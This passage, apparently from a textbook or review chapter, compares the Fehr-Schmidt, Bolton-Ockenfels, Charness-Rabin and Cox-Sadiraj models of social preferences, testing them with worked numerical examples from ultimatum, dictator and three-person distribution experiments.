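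If the rules allow only whole dollars, anyone with b above 200 prefers 5 dollars to 6, so the model can produce equal splits. To explain equal splits when the options are finer, Bolton and Ockenfels allow extra money to add nothing to a person's utility. Engelmann and Strobel point out that this contradicts the model's assumption that people strictly prefer more money at a given share.

The Fehr-Schmidt function has a sharp corner at equality, so it can explain gifts of exactly half but not gifts of 20 or 30 percent, which ERC explains easily. Andreoni and Bernheim, whose argument Cooper and Kagel find persuasive, think people who split equally are following a norm and want to appear fair. If they are right, no model of preferences over payoffs should be expected to explain the cluster at one half.

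In both the Fehr-Schmidt and Bolton-Ockenfels models, a dictator never gives so much that the recipient ends up richer. Cox and Sadiraj (2005), in *Direct Tests of Models of Social Preferences*, gave dictators and recipients 10 dollars each and tripled whatever the dictators sent. Sending even 1 dollar leaves the dictator with 9 dollars and the recipient with 13, so the dictator has less money than before and less than half of the total. Nineteen of the 30 dictators sent something.

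### Markets and cooperation

When nine proposers compete for one responder, an equal share among the ten players is 10 percent. A losing proposer gets nothing. As long as the highest offer is below 10 dollars, a loser can outbid it and still keep some money, but no more than 1 dollar. Winning this way satisfies both motives, because it brings more money and a share closer to 10 percent, so the bidding goes on until the responder gets everything. Fehr and Schmidt needed to keep beta below 1 to reach this result, but ERC requires no limit on how much people dislike being ahead.

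In the prisoner's dilemma, wanting more money and wanting an equal share can conflict. With the payoffs used earlier, two cooperators earn 30 dollars each, and a player who defects against a cooperator earns 35 of the 50 dollars, or 70 percent. With a = 1, defecting is worth 35 − (b/2) × 0.2², which is less than 30 if b is above 250. The person with b = 100 would defect. Against a defector, cooperating brings 15 dollars and a 30 percent share, while defecting brings 20 dollars and an equal share, so everyone defects.

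A player who is unsure what the other will do cooperates only if they think the other is more likely than not to cooperate. If they put that probability at 75 percent, their b must exceed 500. A higher return on contributions lowers the b required. If m is 0.9 instead of 0.75, a player who is sure the other will cooperate needs a b of only about 125.

If the players move in sequence, a second mover with a high enough b answers cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, because matching the first move keeps the shares equal. This resembles reciprocity, but the second mover has no wish to repay anyone, so the model predicts the same response if a computer made the first move.

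### Ignoring how the rest is divided

A person whose share is 1/n has the average payoff. ERC therefore implies that people compare themselves with the group average and are indifferent to how the others divide the rest. If 5 dollars move from Ann to Ben, Carla's utility does not change. Suppose Carla chooses between (900, 300, 600) and (575, 575, 575), with her payoff listed last. Both allocations give her exactly a third of the total, so ERC predicts that she will take the extra 25 however much she cares about her share. However, 54 percent of the people who faced this choice took the equal allocation.

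The best evidence for the claim comes from a three-person ultimatum game by Güth and van Damme (1998), *Information, Strategic Behavior and Fairness in Ultimatum Bargaining*. A proposer divided 120 points among all three players. A second player, the responder, could accept or reject the division, and a rejection left everyone with nothing. The third player, the dummy, made no decision. Depending on the condition, the responder saw the whole proposal, only their own share, or only the dummy's share.

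Proposers gave the dummy very little. When responders could see everything, a typical late proposal gave about 70 points to the proposer, 40 to the responder and 10 to the dummy. Responders almost always accepted, and Güth and van Damme could not attribute any rejection to a low share for the dummy. In the sessions where groups went through all three conditions, responders rejected 1 proposal in 108 when they saw everything and 3 in 108 when they saw only their own part. ERC predicts this, since a responder who knows their own part and the total knows everything that matters in the model. Responders rejected 18 in 108 when they saw only the dummy's part and had to guess their own. Groups that stayed in one condition throughout rejected about 8 percent of proposals, whichever condition they were in.

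Bolton and Ockenfels drew on this game in a 1998 paper. As Kagel and Wolfe summarise their argument, an equal share here is one third, and no responder rejected an offer of a third or more. In two-person games, people often reject offers below 40 percent. If responders had ignored the dummy and compared themselves only with the proposer, their share would have been 40 points out of 110, or 36 percent, and they should have rejected it more often.

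The Fehr-Schmidt model does only slightly worse. A Fehr-Schmidt responder values the typical proposal at 40 − 15 × alpha − 15 × beta, and so rejects it only if alpha and beta add up to more than about 2.7. In Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 population, only the 10 percent with an alpha of 4 would reject.

Kagel and Wolfe changed the game to make it a harder test. Their proposers divided 15 dollars without knowing which of the other two players would be the responder, and after a rejection the player not chosen received a consolation prize of 0, 1, 3 or 12 dollars. If a responder rejects 3 dollars in the division (9, 3, 3) and there is no prize, everyone gets zero, which ERC counts as an equal share. With a prize of even 1 dollar, the total is no longer zero and the responder gets none of it. ERC therefore predicts that any prize will eliminate rejections.

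The prize made almost no difference. Responders rejected 21 percent of offers without a prize and between 15 and 22 percent with one. The Fehr-Schmidt model also predicts that a prize of 12 dollars would stop nearly all rejections, but responders still rejected 20 percent of offers. They behaved as if the third person were not there. This fits the earlier game, in which responders accepted low payoffs for the dummy, but not the idea that people compare themselves with the whole group.

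Cooper and Kagel think this also casts doubt on both models' explanation of markets, which assumes that people compare themselves with everyone in the market. The problem seems limited for ERC, because a losing bidder has a zero share of any group in which someone else gets paid, and would therefore outbid the others even if the comparison included only the responder.

Other responders do pay attention to the third person. Riedl and Výrašteková (2002), in *Social Preferences in Three-Player Ultimatum Game Experiments*, replaced the dummy with a second responder and asked both responders in advance which of the possible proposals they would accept. In two of the three versions, ERC predicts that people set a minimum for their own share and ignore what the other responder gets. Across the experiment, about half the responders did so. The rest also considered the other responder's share, some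 rejecting proposals that gave that person too little and others rejecting proposals that gave them too much. In *How Werner Güth's ultimatum game shaped our understanding of social behavior*, a retrospective by van Damme, Binmore and colleagues (2014), van Damme concludes from the three-person game that behaviour depends heavily on context.

ERC can explain why someone might punish in a public-goods game, but not why they would choose the free rider over a fellow contributor. In the earlier example, a free rider ends with 44 dollars and three contributors with 24 each, so each contributor has 20.7 percent of the 116 dollars. A contributor who pays 4 dollars to take 20 from the free rider is left with 20 of 92 dollars, or 21.7 percent. Paying 4 dollars to take 20 from another contributor raises the punisher's share by the same amount.

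In the Fehr-Schmidt model, it matters who is punished. Punishing the free rider reduces the sum of the gaps to richer members from 20 to 12. Punishing a contributor raises it to 28 and also puts the punisher 16 dollars ahead of the victim. Real punishers do target free riders. Fehr and Schmidt (2006), in *The Economics of Fairness, Reciprocity and Altruism*, describe an experiment in which people could choose between a group with punishment and one without. They came to prefer the first, where members punished free riders until everyone contributed and nobody needed punishing. If punishers had picked their targets at random, the threat would have given selfish members no reason to contribute, because contributing would not have protected them.

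## The Charness-Rabin model: the total and the worst-off

In both the Fehr-Schmidt and Bolton-Ockenfels models, people who are behind want those who are ahead to have less. Charness and Rabin instead assume that people want everyone to have more money, including those already richer than they are, and care most about whoever has the least. They called these quasi-maximin preferences in a working paper of January 2000 and later renamed them social-welfare preferences. Earlier experiments by Frohlich and Oppenheimer had suggested similar preferences, since groups that had to agree on a distribution tended to choose a high total with a minimum income for each member.

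### Two weights

The model has two parameters, lambda and delta, which both lie between 0 and 1:

U = (1 − lambda) × own payoff + lambda × [delta × lowest payoff + (1 − delta) × total payoff].

The expression in square brackets is the welfare of the group, and lambda is the weight a person puts on it. If lambda is 0, the person cares only about their own money. If lambda is 1, the person judges the outcome as an outsider would, counting their own payoff only as part of the total and, if they are the poorest, as the lowest payoff.

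Delta sets the relative weights of maximin and efficiency in the concern for the group. If delta is 1, the group's welfare is the payoff of its poorest member, a standard associated with the philosopher John Rawls. If delta is 0, it is the group's total payoff, however it is divided.

Suppose Carla's lambda and delta are both 0.5. If someone else is the poorest member, an extra dollar for that person is worth 0.5 to her, half of it because the lowest payoff rises and half because the total does. A dollar for any other member is worth 0.25. A dollar for herself is worth 0.75, or 1 if she is the poorest.

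When Carla compares (575, 575, 575) with (900, 300, 600), Ben's gain of 275 from the equal allocation is worth 137.5 to her. Ann's loss of 325 counts for 81.25 and Carla's own loss of 25 for 18.75, so she prefers the equal allocation by 37.5. She chooses it because Ben would be poor under the unequal one, and it does not bother her that Ann would be ahead. If delta were below about 0.21, Carla would choose the unequal allocation however high her lambda was. She would also choose it if it gave Ann more than 1,050 instead of 900, because Ann's loss and her own would then together outweigh Ben's gain. In the Fehr-Schmidt model, a richer Ann would give Carla more reason to choose equality.

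The formula is a simplification. In a large group it gives the second-poorest member no more weight than the richest, and Charness and Rabin acknowledge that a gradual scale would be more realistic. In the working paper, they also discuss how the model should treat gambles. Suppose someone who cares only about the lowest payoff can have (5, 5) for certain or toss a coin between (8, 2) and (4, 10). The toss gives each person 6 on average, but the lowest payoff will be either 2 or 4. Charness and Rabin average these to 3, so in their model this person prefers (5, 5).

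### Ahead and behind

For two people, Charness and Rabin use a simpler form:

U = (1 − rho) × self + rho × other, if the decider has more;

U = (1 − sigma) × self + sigma × other, if the other person has more.

Rho is the weight on the other person's payoff when one is ahead, and sigma is the weight when one is behind. With quasi-maximin preferences, both weights are positive and rho is at least as large as sigma. With inequity aversion, rho is positive and sigma is negative. If neither weight is positive and sigma is no larger than rho, the person is competitive and always likes to do better than the other. For two people, the Fehr-Schmidt model is the same formula with rho equal to beta and sigma equal to minus alpha, so the models differ only in the sign of sigma.

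Rho and sigma follow from lambda and delta. When the decider is ahead, the other person has the lowest payoff, and the general formula becomes

(1 − lambda) × self + lambda × delta × other + lambda × (1 − delta) × (self + other)

= (1 − lambda × delta) × self + lambda × other.

When the decider is behind, the decider has the lowest payoff, and the formula becomes

(1 − lambda) × self + lambda × delta × self + lambda × (1 − delta) × (self + other)

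= self + lambda × (1 − delta) × other.

In both cases the weights on the two payoffs add up to 1 + lambda × (1 − delta). Dividing by this number makes them add up to 1 without changing any decision, and gives

rho = lambda / (1 + lambda × (1 − delta));

sigma = lambda × (1 − delta) / (1 + lambda × (1 − delta)).

The article's appendix misprints the other person's weight when the decider is ahead as lambda × delta instead of lambda, but its final formulas are correct.

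If lambda and delta are both 0.5, then lambda × (1 − delta) is 0.25, so rho is 0.5/1.25 = 0.4 and sigma is 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. A person with these weights who is ahead will give up a dollar if the other person gains more than $1.50. If the person is behind, the gain must be more than $4. Other values of lambda and delta give other prices:

| Lambda | Delta | Rho | Sigma | Gain needed to give up $1 when ahead | Gain needed when behind |
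|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 0 | 0 | never gives | never gives |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | $2 | $2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 | $1.50 | $4 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | $1 | never gives |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | $1 | $1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | any gain | never gives |

A higher lambda raises both weights, while a higher delta raises rho and lowers sigma. As Fehr and Charness point out, a concern for the total is the only reason in this model to help someone richer, so sigma is zero when delta is 1. An experimenter who has estimated rho and sigma can calculate delta as 1 − sigma/rho and lambda as rho/(1 − sigma).

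These preferences can make people match what they expect others to do. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a player with a rho of 0.4 and a sigma of 0.2 who faces a cooperator values cooperating at 30 and defecting at 0.6 × 35 + 0.4 × 15 = 27. Against a defector, the same player values cooperating at 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 35 = 19 and defecting at 20. The player therefore does what the other player is expected to do, without any wish to reward or punish. With a sigma above 0.25, the player would cooperate even with a defector.

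### Why nobody rejects an offer

A person with a lambda above 0 and a delta below 1 never makes a Pareto-damaging choice, because such a choice lowers the total payoff and cannot raise the lowest payoff or the person's own.

This means the model cannot explain rejections in the ultimatum game. A responder with a sigma of 0.2 values the offer (8, 2) at 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.2, and rejecting it is worth zero. The same responder would even accept (10, 0), which is worth 2, because they would rather the proposer have the money than nobody. A selfish responder would be indifferent. For the same reason, nobody in the model would pay to punish a free rider in a public-goods game.

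Charness and Rabin think that people reject offers in order to retaliate, so they add a third parameter, theta, for reciprocity. If the other person has misbehaved, rho and sigma both fall by theta.

Suppose the other person could have chosen (550, 550) but instead leaves the decider to choose between (400, 400) and (750, 375). A decider with a sigma of 0.2 and no grudge values (750, 375) at 450, and gives up 25 to choose it. If the decider does hold a grudge, a theta of 0.15 reduces the weight on the other person to 0.05. (750, 375) is then worth about 394, so the decider takes (400, 400). Charness and Rabin call this concern withdrawal, because the decider stops giving up money to help the other person but does not give up money to hurt them.

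Punishment requires a much larger theta. Rejecting (8, 2) is worthwhile only if the weight on the proposer's payoff is below minus one third, so a responder with a sigma of 0.2 needs a theta above 0.53. Charness and Rabin estimated theta at about 0.11 (their table of results prints it with a minus sign), and few of their responders rejected such splits. A minority may retaliate strongly even when the average theta is small, but that average cannot by itself explain the frequent rejections in ordinary ultimatum games.

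The formula also does not define misbehaviour, so the researcher has to decide which actions count. It includes only whether the other person misbehaved, not how badly.

### Reciprocal-fairness equilibrium

In the first appendix to their article, Charness and Rabin try to derive misbehaviour from the players' own standards. Players ask what lambda would explain another player's behaviour, and compare it with lambda*, the weight they think a decent person should put on the welfare of the group. Any shortfall is that player's demerit, d:

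d = lambda* − the lambda implied by the player's behaviour, or zero if there is no shortfall.

If delta is 0.5 and the first mover who passed up (550, 550) expected to get 750 and leave the other player with 375, the first mover's lambda must be below about 0.73. Passing up (550, 550) is then misbehavior if the standard is 0.8, but may be acceptable if the standard is 0.7.

A demerit changes how the others value that player's payoff, and three more parameters, b, k and f, control the change:

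- When the others look for the poorest member of the group, they add b × d to the player's payoff, so they worry less about the player being poor.
- When they add up the total, they reduce the weight on the player's payoff from 1 to 1 − k × d, or to zero if that is negative.
- They subtract f × d × the player's payoff from the welfare of the group, which can make them want the player to have less.

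The parameters b and k can only remove goodwill, so punishment depends on f. Suppose a responder whose lambda and delta are 0.5 has lost all concern for the proposer. The offer (8, 2) is then worth 2 − 0.5 × f × d × 8 to the responder, who rejects it if f × d is more than 0.5.

In a reciprocal-fairness equilibrium, every player does the best they can given the others' strategies and demerits, and the demerits follow from what the players do. Strategies and demerits depend on each other because being harsh to someone who deserves it does not count as misbehaviour. Nobody earns a bonus for exceeding the standard. Charness and Rabin justify leaving out such rewards for kindness by citing the weak evidence for them in their own and others' experiments.

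Charness and Rabin prove that every game has at least one reciprocal-fairness equilibrium. In their simpler model without demerits, players only maximise their quasi-maximin utility. Every equilibrium of that model is also a reciprocal-fairness equilibrium if each player's lambda is at least lambda*. In the prisoner's dilemma above, for example, two players with a rho of 0.4 and a sigma of 0.2 may both cooperate or both defect. If players expect more of each other than they are willing to do themselves, mutual defection may be the only equilibrium.

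The model is hard to apply because it permits too much in some respects and too little in others. It has six parameters (lambda, lambda*, delta, b, k and f), and sometimes it barely restricts the demerits. The working paper includes a game in which the first mover can take 800 and leave the other person with nothing, or let that person choose between (400, 400) and (750, 375). If the first mover takes 800, the other person's choice has no effect. That choice is then compatible with any lambda, so the first mover may assign the other person a large demerit. Taking everything can therefore be an equilibrium even for an unselfish first mover, who is hostile to someone who has done no harm.

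The model assumes that all players have the same preferences and predict each other correctly. It therefore excludes even a minority who dislike inequality, and cannot describe an experiment in which generous and selfish strangers misjudge one another. Charness and Rabin offered it as a way of thinking about their results, not as a formula to fit to data. Fehr and Charness acknowledge the objection that it is much more complex than a purely distributional model, and add that reciprocity models in general often have several equilibria, some of them implausible, even in very simple games. They still consider some form of reciprocity necessary, because responders react to what a proposer could have offered as well as to the actual offer.

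### The case against the standard games

Charness and Rabin began their project because they doubted that inequity aversion explained rejections and noticed that economists were explaining the same behaviour in incompatible ways. Rabin attributes rejections and cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma to reciprocity, while Fehr and Schmidt, and Bolton and Ockenfels, attribute both to a dislike of inequality. Andreoni and Miller explain gifts in dictator games by something close to quasi-maximin preferences.

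The standard games cannot separate inequity aversion from other motives. In the ultimatum game, rejecting a low offer always follows a provocation, and the responder cannot punish the proposer without narrowing the gap between their payoffs. The games used to study helping have a similar problem. In a prisoner's dilemma, cooperating with a cooperator raises the total payoff and keeps the other player from falling behind, and that player has done nothing to provoke a defection. Inequity aversion may fit such games well only because they allow no other departure from self-interest, and because reciprocity predicts the same departures.

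Charness and Rabin also used this argument to criticize Rabin's earlier model. They wrote that it was misleading to interpret such help as repayment for kindness, since people help about as much when nobody has been kind to them.

They designed 29 games, which 467 people played, to separate the motives. Four of the choices, as (other, self), show the method:

| Choice | What happened before | What it separates |
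|---|---|---|
| (800, 200) or (0, 0) | Nothing | Removing a gap from retaliating |
| (400, 400) or (350, 350) | The other person turned down (375, 1000) | Retaliating from removing a gap |
| (400, 400) or (750, 375) | Nothing | Raising the total from removing a gap |
| (400, 400) or (750, 375) | The other person turned down (550, 550) | Helping from helping those who behave well |

The criticism convincingly shows that the standard games cannot rule out retaliation as the motive for rejections, but it does not show that retaliation is the motive. In the new choices, removing the gap in (800, 200) costs a player 200, while raising the total in (400, 400) costs only 25. Charness and Rabin acknowledge that equality cost players in their games more on average than increasing the group's welfare, which makes it harder to compare how strongly people want each.

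Charness and Rabin also said that they had not disproved inequity aversion. Their subjects made unusually few Pareto-damaging choices, even after provocation, so the results might not carry over to other games. They suspected that envy has more influence outside the laboratory. In a survey about hypothetical payoffs, reported in the working paper, 62 percent of students said they would choose (400, 400) over (2000, 400). The students had no money at stake, but their answers suggest that people may object to large gaps even if they tolerate small ones.

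People also differ in their preferences. Fehr and Schmidt needed only about 40 percent of the population to dislike inequality strongly, and Charness and Rabin conceded that this was arguably consistent with their results. When their subjects chose between (750, 400) and (400, 400), and received 400 themselves either way, 31 percent chose the equal payoffs, although some of them may have been competitive and simply wanted the other person to have less.

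## Where the three models agree and where they conflict

Charness and Rabin's two weights can describe both their own model and the Fehr-Schmidt model, so for two people these models can be compared weight by weight. The Bolton-Ockenfels model (ERC) needs separate treatment because its weights change with the amounts at stake.

### One scale for two people

A Fehr-Schmidt decider who is ahead has the utility

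self − beta × (self − other) = (1 − beta) × self + beta × other.

If the decider is behind, the utility is

self − alpha × (other − self) = (1 + alpha) × self − alpha × other.

Matching Fehr and Schmidt's weights with Charness and Rabin's gives rho = beta and sigma = −alpha, so the linear versions differ only in the sign of sigma.

Charness and Rabin use the scale to define several kinds of preference:

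| Preference | Rho (when ahead) | Sigma (when behind) |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0 | 0 |
| Competitive | Zero or negative | No larger than rho |
| Inequity-averse | Between 0 and 1 | Negative |
| Social-welfare | Positive, at most 1 | Positive, no larger than rho |

Fehr and Schmidt allow a narrower range than the inequity-averse row. They assume that alpha is at least as large as beta, so sigma must be −rho or lower. Their model excludes someone with a rho of 0.4 and a sigma of −0.1, even though that person dislikes inequality in both directions. It also excludes someone with a rho of 0.4 and a sigma of zero, who helps people who are poorer and is indifferent to those who are richer. Charness and Rabin's formula allows the second person as the limiting case in which delta is 1.

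ERC has no fixed rho or sigma. Take the earlier ERC dictator with a = 1 and b = 100, and work out how much an extra dollar for each person is worth to this dictator at various allocations. If the two values are scaled to add up to 1, as in the Charness-Rabin formula, the weight on the other person's payoff is:

| Allocation (other, self) | Weight on the other's payoff |
|---|---|
| (4, 6) | 0.50 |
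| (5, 5) | 0 |
| (6, 4) | −0.33 |
| (40, 60) | 0.06 |

In the Bolton-Ockenfels model, the weight on the other player's payoff has the same signs as under inequity aversion, but it is zero at equality and shrinks when the same shares apply to a larger sum.

### Four choices between two people

The four choices below come from Charness and Rabin's experiments. The table gives each model's prediction assuming nothing happened before the choice, except where it mentions misbehaviour.

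| Choice | Selfish | Fehr-Schmidt | ERC (quadratic) | Charness-Rabin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (200, 700) or (600, 600) | (200, 700) | (600, 600) if beta is above 0.2 | (600, 600) if b/a is above about 2,590 | (600, 600) if rho is above 0.2 |
| (400, 400) or (750, 375) | (400, 400) | (400, 400) | (400, 400) | (750, 375) if sigma is above 1/15 |
| (800, 200) or (0, 0) | (800, 200) | (0, 0) if alpha is above 1/3 | (0, 0) if b/a is above about 4,440 | (0, 0) only after misbehaviour, if theta is above sigma + 1/3 |
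| (400, 400) or (750, 400) | Indifferent | (400, 400) if alpha is above 0 | (400, 400) if b is above 0 | (750, 400) if sigma is above 0 |

The ERC thresholds look large because payoffs are in experimental units, and 100 units were worth a dollar in the Berkeley sessions. The dictator with b = 100 when payoffs are measured in dollars has a b/a of 10,000 in these units.

A decider who prefers (600, 600) to (200, 700) gives up 100 so that the other person gains 400. The unequal allocation is worth 700 − 500 × rho, which is less than 600 if rho is above 0.2. An ERC decider's share is 7/9 in the unequal allocation, so the penalty is (b/2) × (7/9 − 1/2)², or about 0.0386 × b. The penalty outweighs the extra 100 if b/a is above about 2,590. Choosing (600, 600) therefore rules out selfish and competitive preferences, but is consistent with all three models.

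The choice between (400, 400) and (750, 375) is more informative. The unequal allocation leaves the decider behind, and in the Charness-Rabin model it is worth 375 + 375 × sigma, which is more than 400 if sigma is above 1/15. Fehr-Schmidt and ERC deciders refuse it whatever their parameters, because it gives them less money and puts them at a disadvantage. Accepting it is therefore evidence against both models, but refusing it is not good evidence for either, because selfish and competitive people also refuse, as do people whose concern for the group is mostly concern for its poorest member. With a lambda of 0.5, for example, a Charness-Rabin decider refuses if delta is above about 0.86.

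Choosing (0, 0) over (800, 200) is the same decision as rejecting the ultimatum offer (8, 2), so the thresholds for alpha and theta found earlier still apply. A rejection by an unprovoked decider contradicts the Charness-Rabin model but fits the other two. An ERC decider rejects if the penalty for a 20 percent share, 0.045 × b, is larger than 200 × a.

The choice between (400, 400) and (750, 400) tests for envy without affecting the decider's own payoff, which is 400 either way. The decision depends only on the sign of sigma, so someone with an alpha of 0.01 chooses the equal allocation just as someone with an alpha of 4 does. A selfish person might choose either, and a competitive person also prefers (400, 400). Charness and Rabin describe a choice between (600, 600) and (400, 600) that Charness and Grosskopf added to separate competitive from inequity-averse people. Being ahead in (400,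 600) brings the decider no extra money, so only a competitive person would choose it.

A person from Fehr and Schmidt's population with an alpha of 0.5 and a beta of 0.25 chooses (600, 600) over (200, 700). So does a Charness-Rabin decider with a lambda and delta of 0.5, a rho of 0.4 and a sigma of 0.2, but the two disagree on the other three choices. The Bolton-Ockenfels (ERC) decider with a b/a of 10,000 agrees with the Fehr-Schmidt decider on all four.

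All three models include selfish people as a special or limiting case. A model therefore rules out one of two options only if its social motive favors the same option as self-interest, or if the decider's own payoff is the same in both. Charness and Rabin's subjects made 232 choices in two-person dictator games, and inequity aversion gave a unique prediction for 106 of them, compared with 62 for social-welfare preferences. More of these choices could therefore have contradicted inequity aversion, which matters when comparing how many choices each model can accommodate.

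### Choices with a third person

*Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments*, by Engelmann and Strobel, tests the two equity models against each other. In one game, the decider is a middle earner who receives 5.6 German marks whatever happens and chooses what a richer and a poorer person get. One of the three options gives the richer person 8.2 marks and the poorer person 4.6, and another gives them 9.4 and 2.6.

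Choosing (9.4, 2.6) takes 2 marks from the poorer person and gives only 1.2 to the richer one. A Fehr-Schmidt decider objects because the gap with the richer person grows from 2.6 to 3.8 and the gap with the poorer person from 1 to 3. A Charness-Rabin decider objects because the total falls from 18.4 to 17.6 and the lowest payoff from 4.6 to 2.6. But an ERC decider prefers it because the decider, who is the middle earner, has less than a third of the total, and the smaller total raises that share from 30.4 to 31.8 percent.

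Carla's choice between (575, 575, 575) and (900, 300, 600), with her own payoff last, also sets ERC against the other two models. As an ERC decider she takes the extra 25. She chooses equality in the Fehr-Schmidt model if alpha and beta add up to more than 1/6, and in the Charness-Rabin model if

lambda × (14 × delta − 2) > 1.

With a delta of 0.5, a lambda above 0.2 is enough. Charness and Rabin assume that hardly anyone would choose (575, 575, 575) over (600, 600, 600), so a preference for equality here must come from the payoffs of Ann and Ben.

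In another of Engelmann and Strobel's games, the three models predict three different choices. The decider gets 8 marks in every case:

| Others' payoffs | Total | Decider's share | Gap to the richer person | Gap to the poorer person | Predicted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (16, 5) | 29 | 27.6% | 8 | 3 | Charness-Rabin |
| (13, 3) | 24 | 33.3% | 5 | 5 | ERC |
| (10, 1) | 19 | 42.1% | 2 | 7 | Fehr-Schmidt |

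Each step down the table takes 3 marks from the richer person and 2 from the poorer one, and nobody gains. A Fehr-Schmidt decider chooses the bottom row because each step shrinks the gap with the richer person by 3 and widens the gap with the poorer person by only 2. This prediction relies on the assumption that alpha is at least as large as beta. If alpha were less than two thirds of beta, the Fehr-Schmidt decider would choose (16, 5), as a Charness-Rabin decider does.

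Other three-person choices measure how Charness and Rabin's deciders weigh the total against the lowest payoff. In two of their games, the decider received 500 whatever they chose, but did not know this amount. One game let them give the other two people (400, 400) or (750, 375), and the other let them give (400, 400) or (1200, 0). A quasi-maximin decider chooses (750, 375) if delta is below 13/14, because the total rises by 325 and the lowest payoff falls by only 25. They choose (1200, 0) only if delta is below one half, because the total rises by 400 and the lowest payoff falls by 400. Lambda does not affect either choice because the decider's own payoff is fixed.

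### The corner problem

Linear models have difficulty explaining why people give some of their money but less than half. Suppose a dictator divides 10 dollars. Each dollar given lowers the dictator's utility by 1 − rho and raises it by rho, a net change of 2 × rho − 1 for every dollar up to the equal split. The dictator therefore gives nothing if rho is below 0.5 and gives until both have 5 dollars if rho is above 0.5. At the equal split, the weight on the other player's payoff drops from rho to sigma, so giving stops unless sigma is also above 0.5, which Charness and Rabin suggest ruling out.

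Fehr and Schmidt acknowledged that the data clearly refute this prediction. In an experiment by Forsythe and colleagues, about 20 percent of dictators gave nothing, 20 percent gave half and 60 percent gave something in between. Early work by Andreoni and Miller fit the prediction better, with about 40 percent giving nothing and 40 percent giving half. Averages can hide the problem, because the average gift would still be the usual 20 percent if 40 percent of dictators gave half and everyone else gave nothing.

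The Charness-Rabin model makes a more extreme prediction when a gift raises the total. In *Direct Tests of Individual Preferences for Efficiency and Equity*, Cox and Sadiraj (2010) analyse a dictator game in which both people start with 10 dollars and gifts are tripled. Each dollar sent changes a Charness-Rabin dictator's utility by 4 × sigma − 1, so the dictator sends all 10 dollars if sigma is above 0.25 and nothing if it is below. Half of the 30 dictators sent an amount in between. The linear model can explain these choices only if their sigma is exactly 0.25, which would make them indifferent between all amounts.

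### Curved utility

To explain gifts in between, the wish to give has to weaken gradually as the gift grows. Fehr and Schmidt suggested that each additional dollar of a person's lead might bother them more than the one before. One way to write this for a decider who is ahead is

U = self − beta × gap − q × gap².

Giving a dollar costs the dictator 1 and narrows the gap by 2, so the dictator stops when 2 × beta + 4 × q × gap equals 1. With a beta of 0.2 and a q of 0.025, the dictator stops at a gap of 6, keeping 8 dollars and giving 2. Someone with a beta of 0.5 or more still gives exactly half. A population with different betas can therefore produce both intermediate gifts and a cluster at the equal split. Fehr and Schmidt argue that such a change would not affect their main results for markets and public goods.

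But no curve of this kind can explain the tripled gifts, which leave the dictator with less than the recipient. To explain them, a model must put positive weight on the payoff of someone richer than the dictator.

Cox and Sadiraj's own model, egocentric altruism, has this property. With the symbols changed to avoid confusion with alpha and theta, it is

U = (self^c + w × other^c) / c,

where w is at least 0 and below 1, and c is below 1. If c is zero, the formula becomes self × other^w. If c were 1, this would be the simple fixed-weight utility from the beginning. A lower c makes people care relatively more about whoever has less. The amount a person will pay for the other to gain a dollar is

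w × (self / other)^(1 − c).

Suppose w and c are both 0.5. To give the other person a dollar, the dictator will pay 50 cents when both have the same amount, a dollar when the dictator has four times as much, and 25 cents when the dictator has a quarter as much. In the ordinary dictator game, each dollar the other person receives costs the dictator a dollar, so the dictator stops at a ratio of four to one and gives $2 out of $10. When gifts are tripled, each dollar received costs the dictator only 33 cents. If both start with $10, the dictator sends $2.38, which leaves the other person with 2.25 times as much as the dictator. The dictator therefore makes an intermediate gift in both games.

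Cox, Friedman and Gjerstad (2005), in *A Tractable Model of Reciprocity and Fairness*, note that a positive weight in this kind of formula implies concern for efficiency and greater concern for people with less, whereas Charness and Rabin need separate terms for the total and the lowest payoff. Their focus on the lowest payoff can also be too narrow. In one of Cox and Sadiraj's games, a dictator with 15 dollars chooses between (8, 17, 20) and (9, 10, 26) for three other people. A quasi-maximin dictator chooses (9, 10, 26), because the lowest payoff is a dollar higher and the total is the same. An egocentric altruist considers all three payoffs and chooses (8, 17, 20).

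Curvature also has drawbacks. In the linear models, adding the same show-up fee to both people's payoffs never changes a choice, but in the curved model it can. If the dictator in the example counts a $5 fee for each person, as Cox and Sadiraj do, the tripled gift rises from $2.38 to $3.57, while the gift in the ordinary dictator game falls from $2 to nothing. The researcher therefore has to decide which money people take into account. Egocentric altruism also gives equality no special role. Since w is below 1, a dictator gives less than half in the ordinary game unless the available amounts force a choice between half and something much lower. And since w is never negative, the model cannot explain why anyone rejects an ultimatum offer. Cox, Friedman and Gjerstad allow the weight to become negative after unkind treatment.

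Researchers also cannot assume a different curvature of inequity aversion for each game. Engelmann and Strobel let a decider with 4 marks choose between options that included (14, 5) and (8, 7) for the other two people. The gaps are 10 and 1 under (14, 5) and 4 and 3 under (8, 7), so an inequity-averse person normally prefers (8, 7). To choose (14, 5), such a person would have to dislike a gap of 10 barely more than a gap of 4. Engelmann and Strobel object that the opposite curvature explains intermediate gifts by dictators. Their objection is not decisive, because people might respond differently when they are ahead, like the dictator, than when they are behind, like this decider. But a model with opposite curvature in the two positions would be much harder to refute.

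In the game where the three models predict three different choices, adding curvature to the Fehr-Schmidt model can make its prediction match ERC's. If a Fehr-Schmidt decider squares each gap before weighting it, and their alpha is only slightly larger than their beta, they choose (13, 3), as an ERC decider would, instead of (10, 1).

### Games that hide the differences

When two people divide a fixed sum, a gift from the richer to the poorer raises the lower payoff and narrows the gap without changing the total. Beta and rho then have the same threshold, so the linear Fehr-Schmidt and Charness-Rabin models make identical predictions for dictators. Curved inequity aversion and ERC can also coincide. An ERC dictator with a = 1 and b = 100 ranks every division of 10 dollars the same way as a curved Fehr-Schmidt dictator with a beta of zero and a q of 1/8 when ahead, and both keep 6 dollars.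 But if the sum is 20 dollars, the ERC dictator keeps 14 and the Fehr-Schmidt dictator keeps 11.

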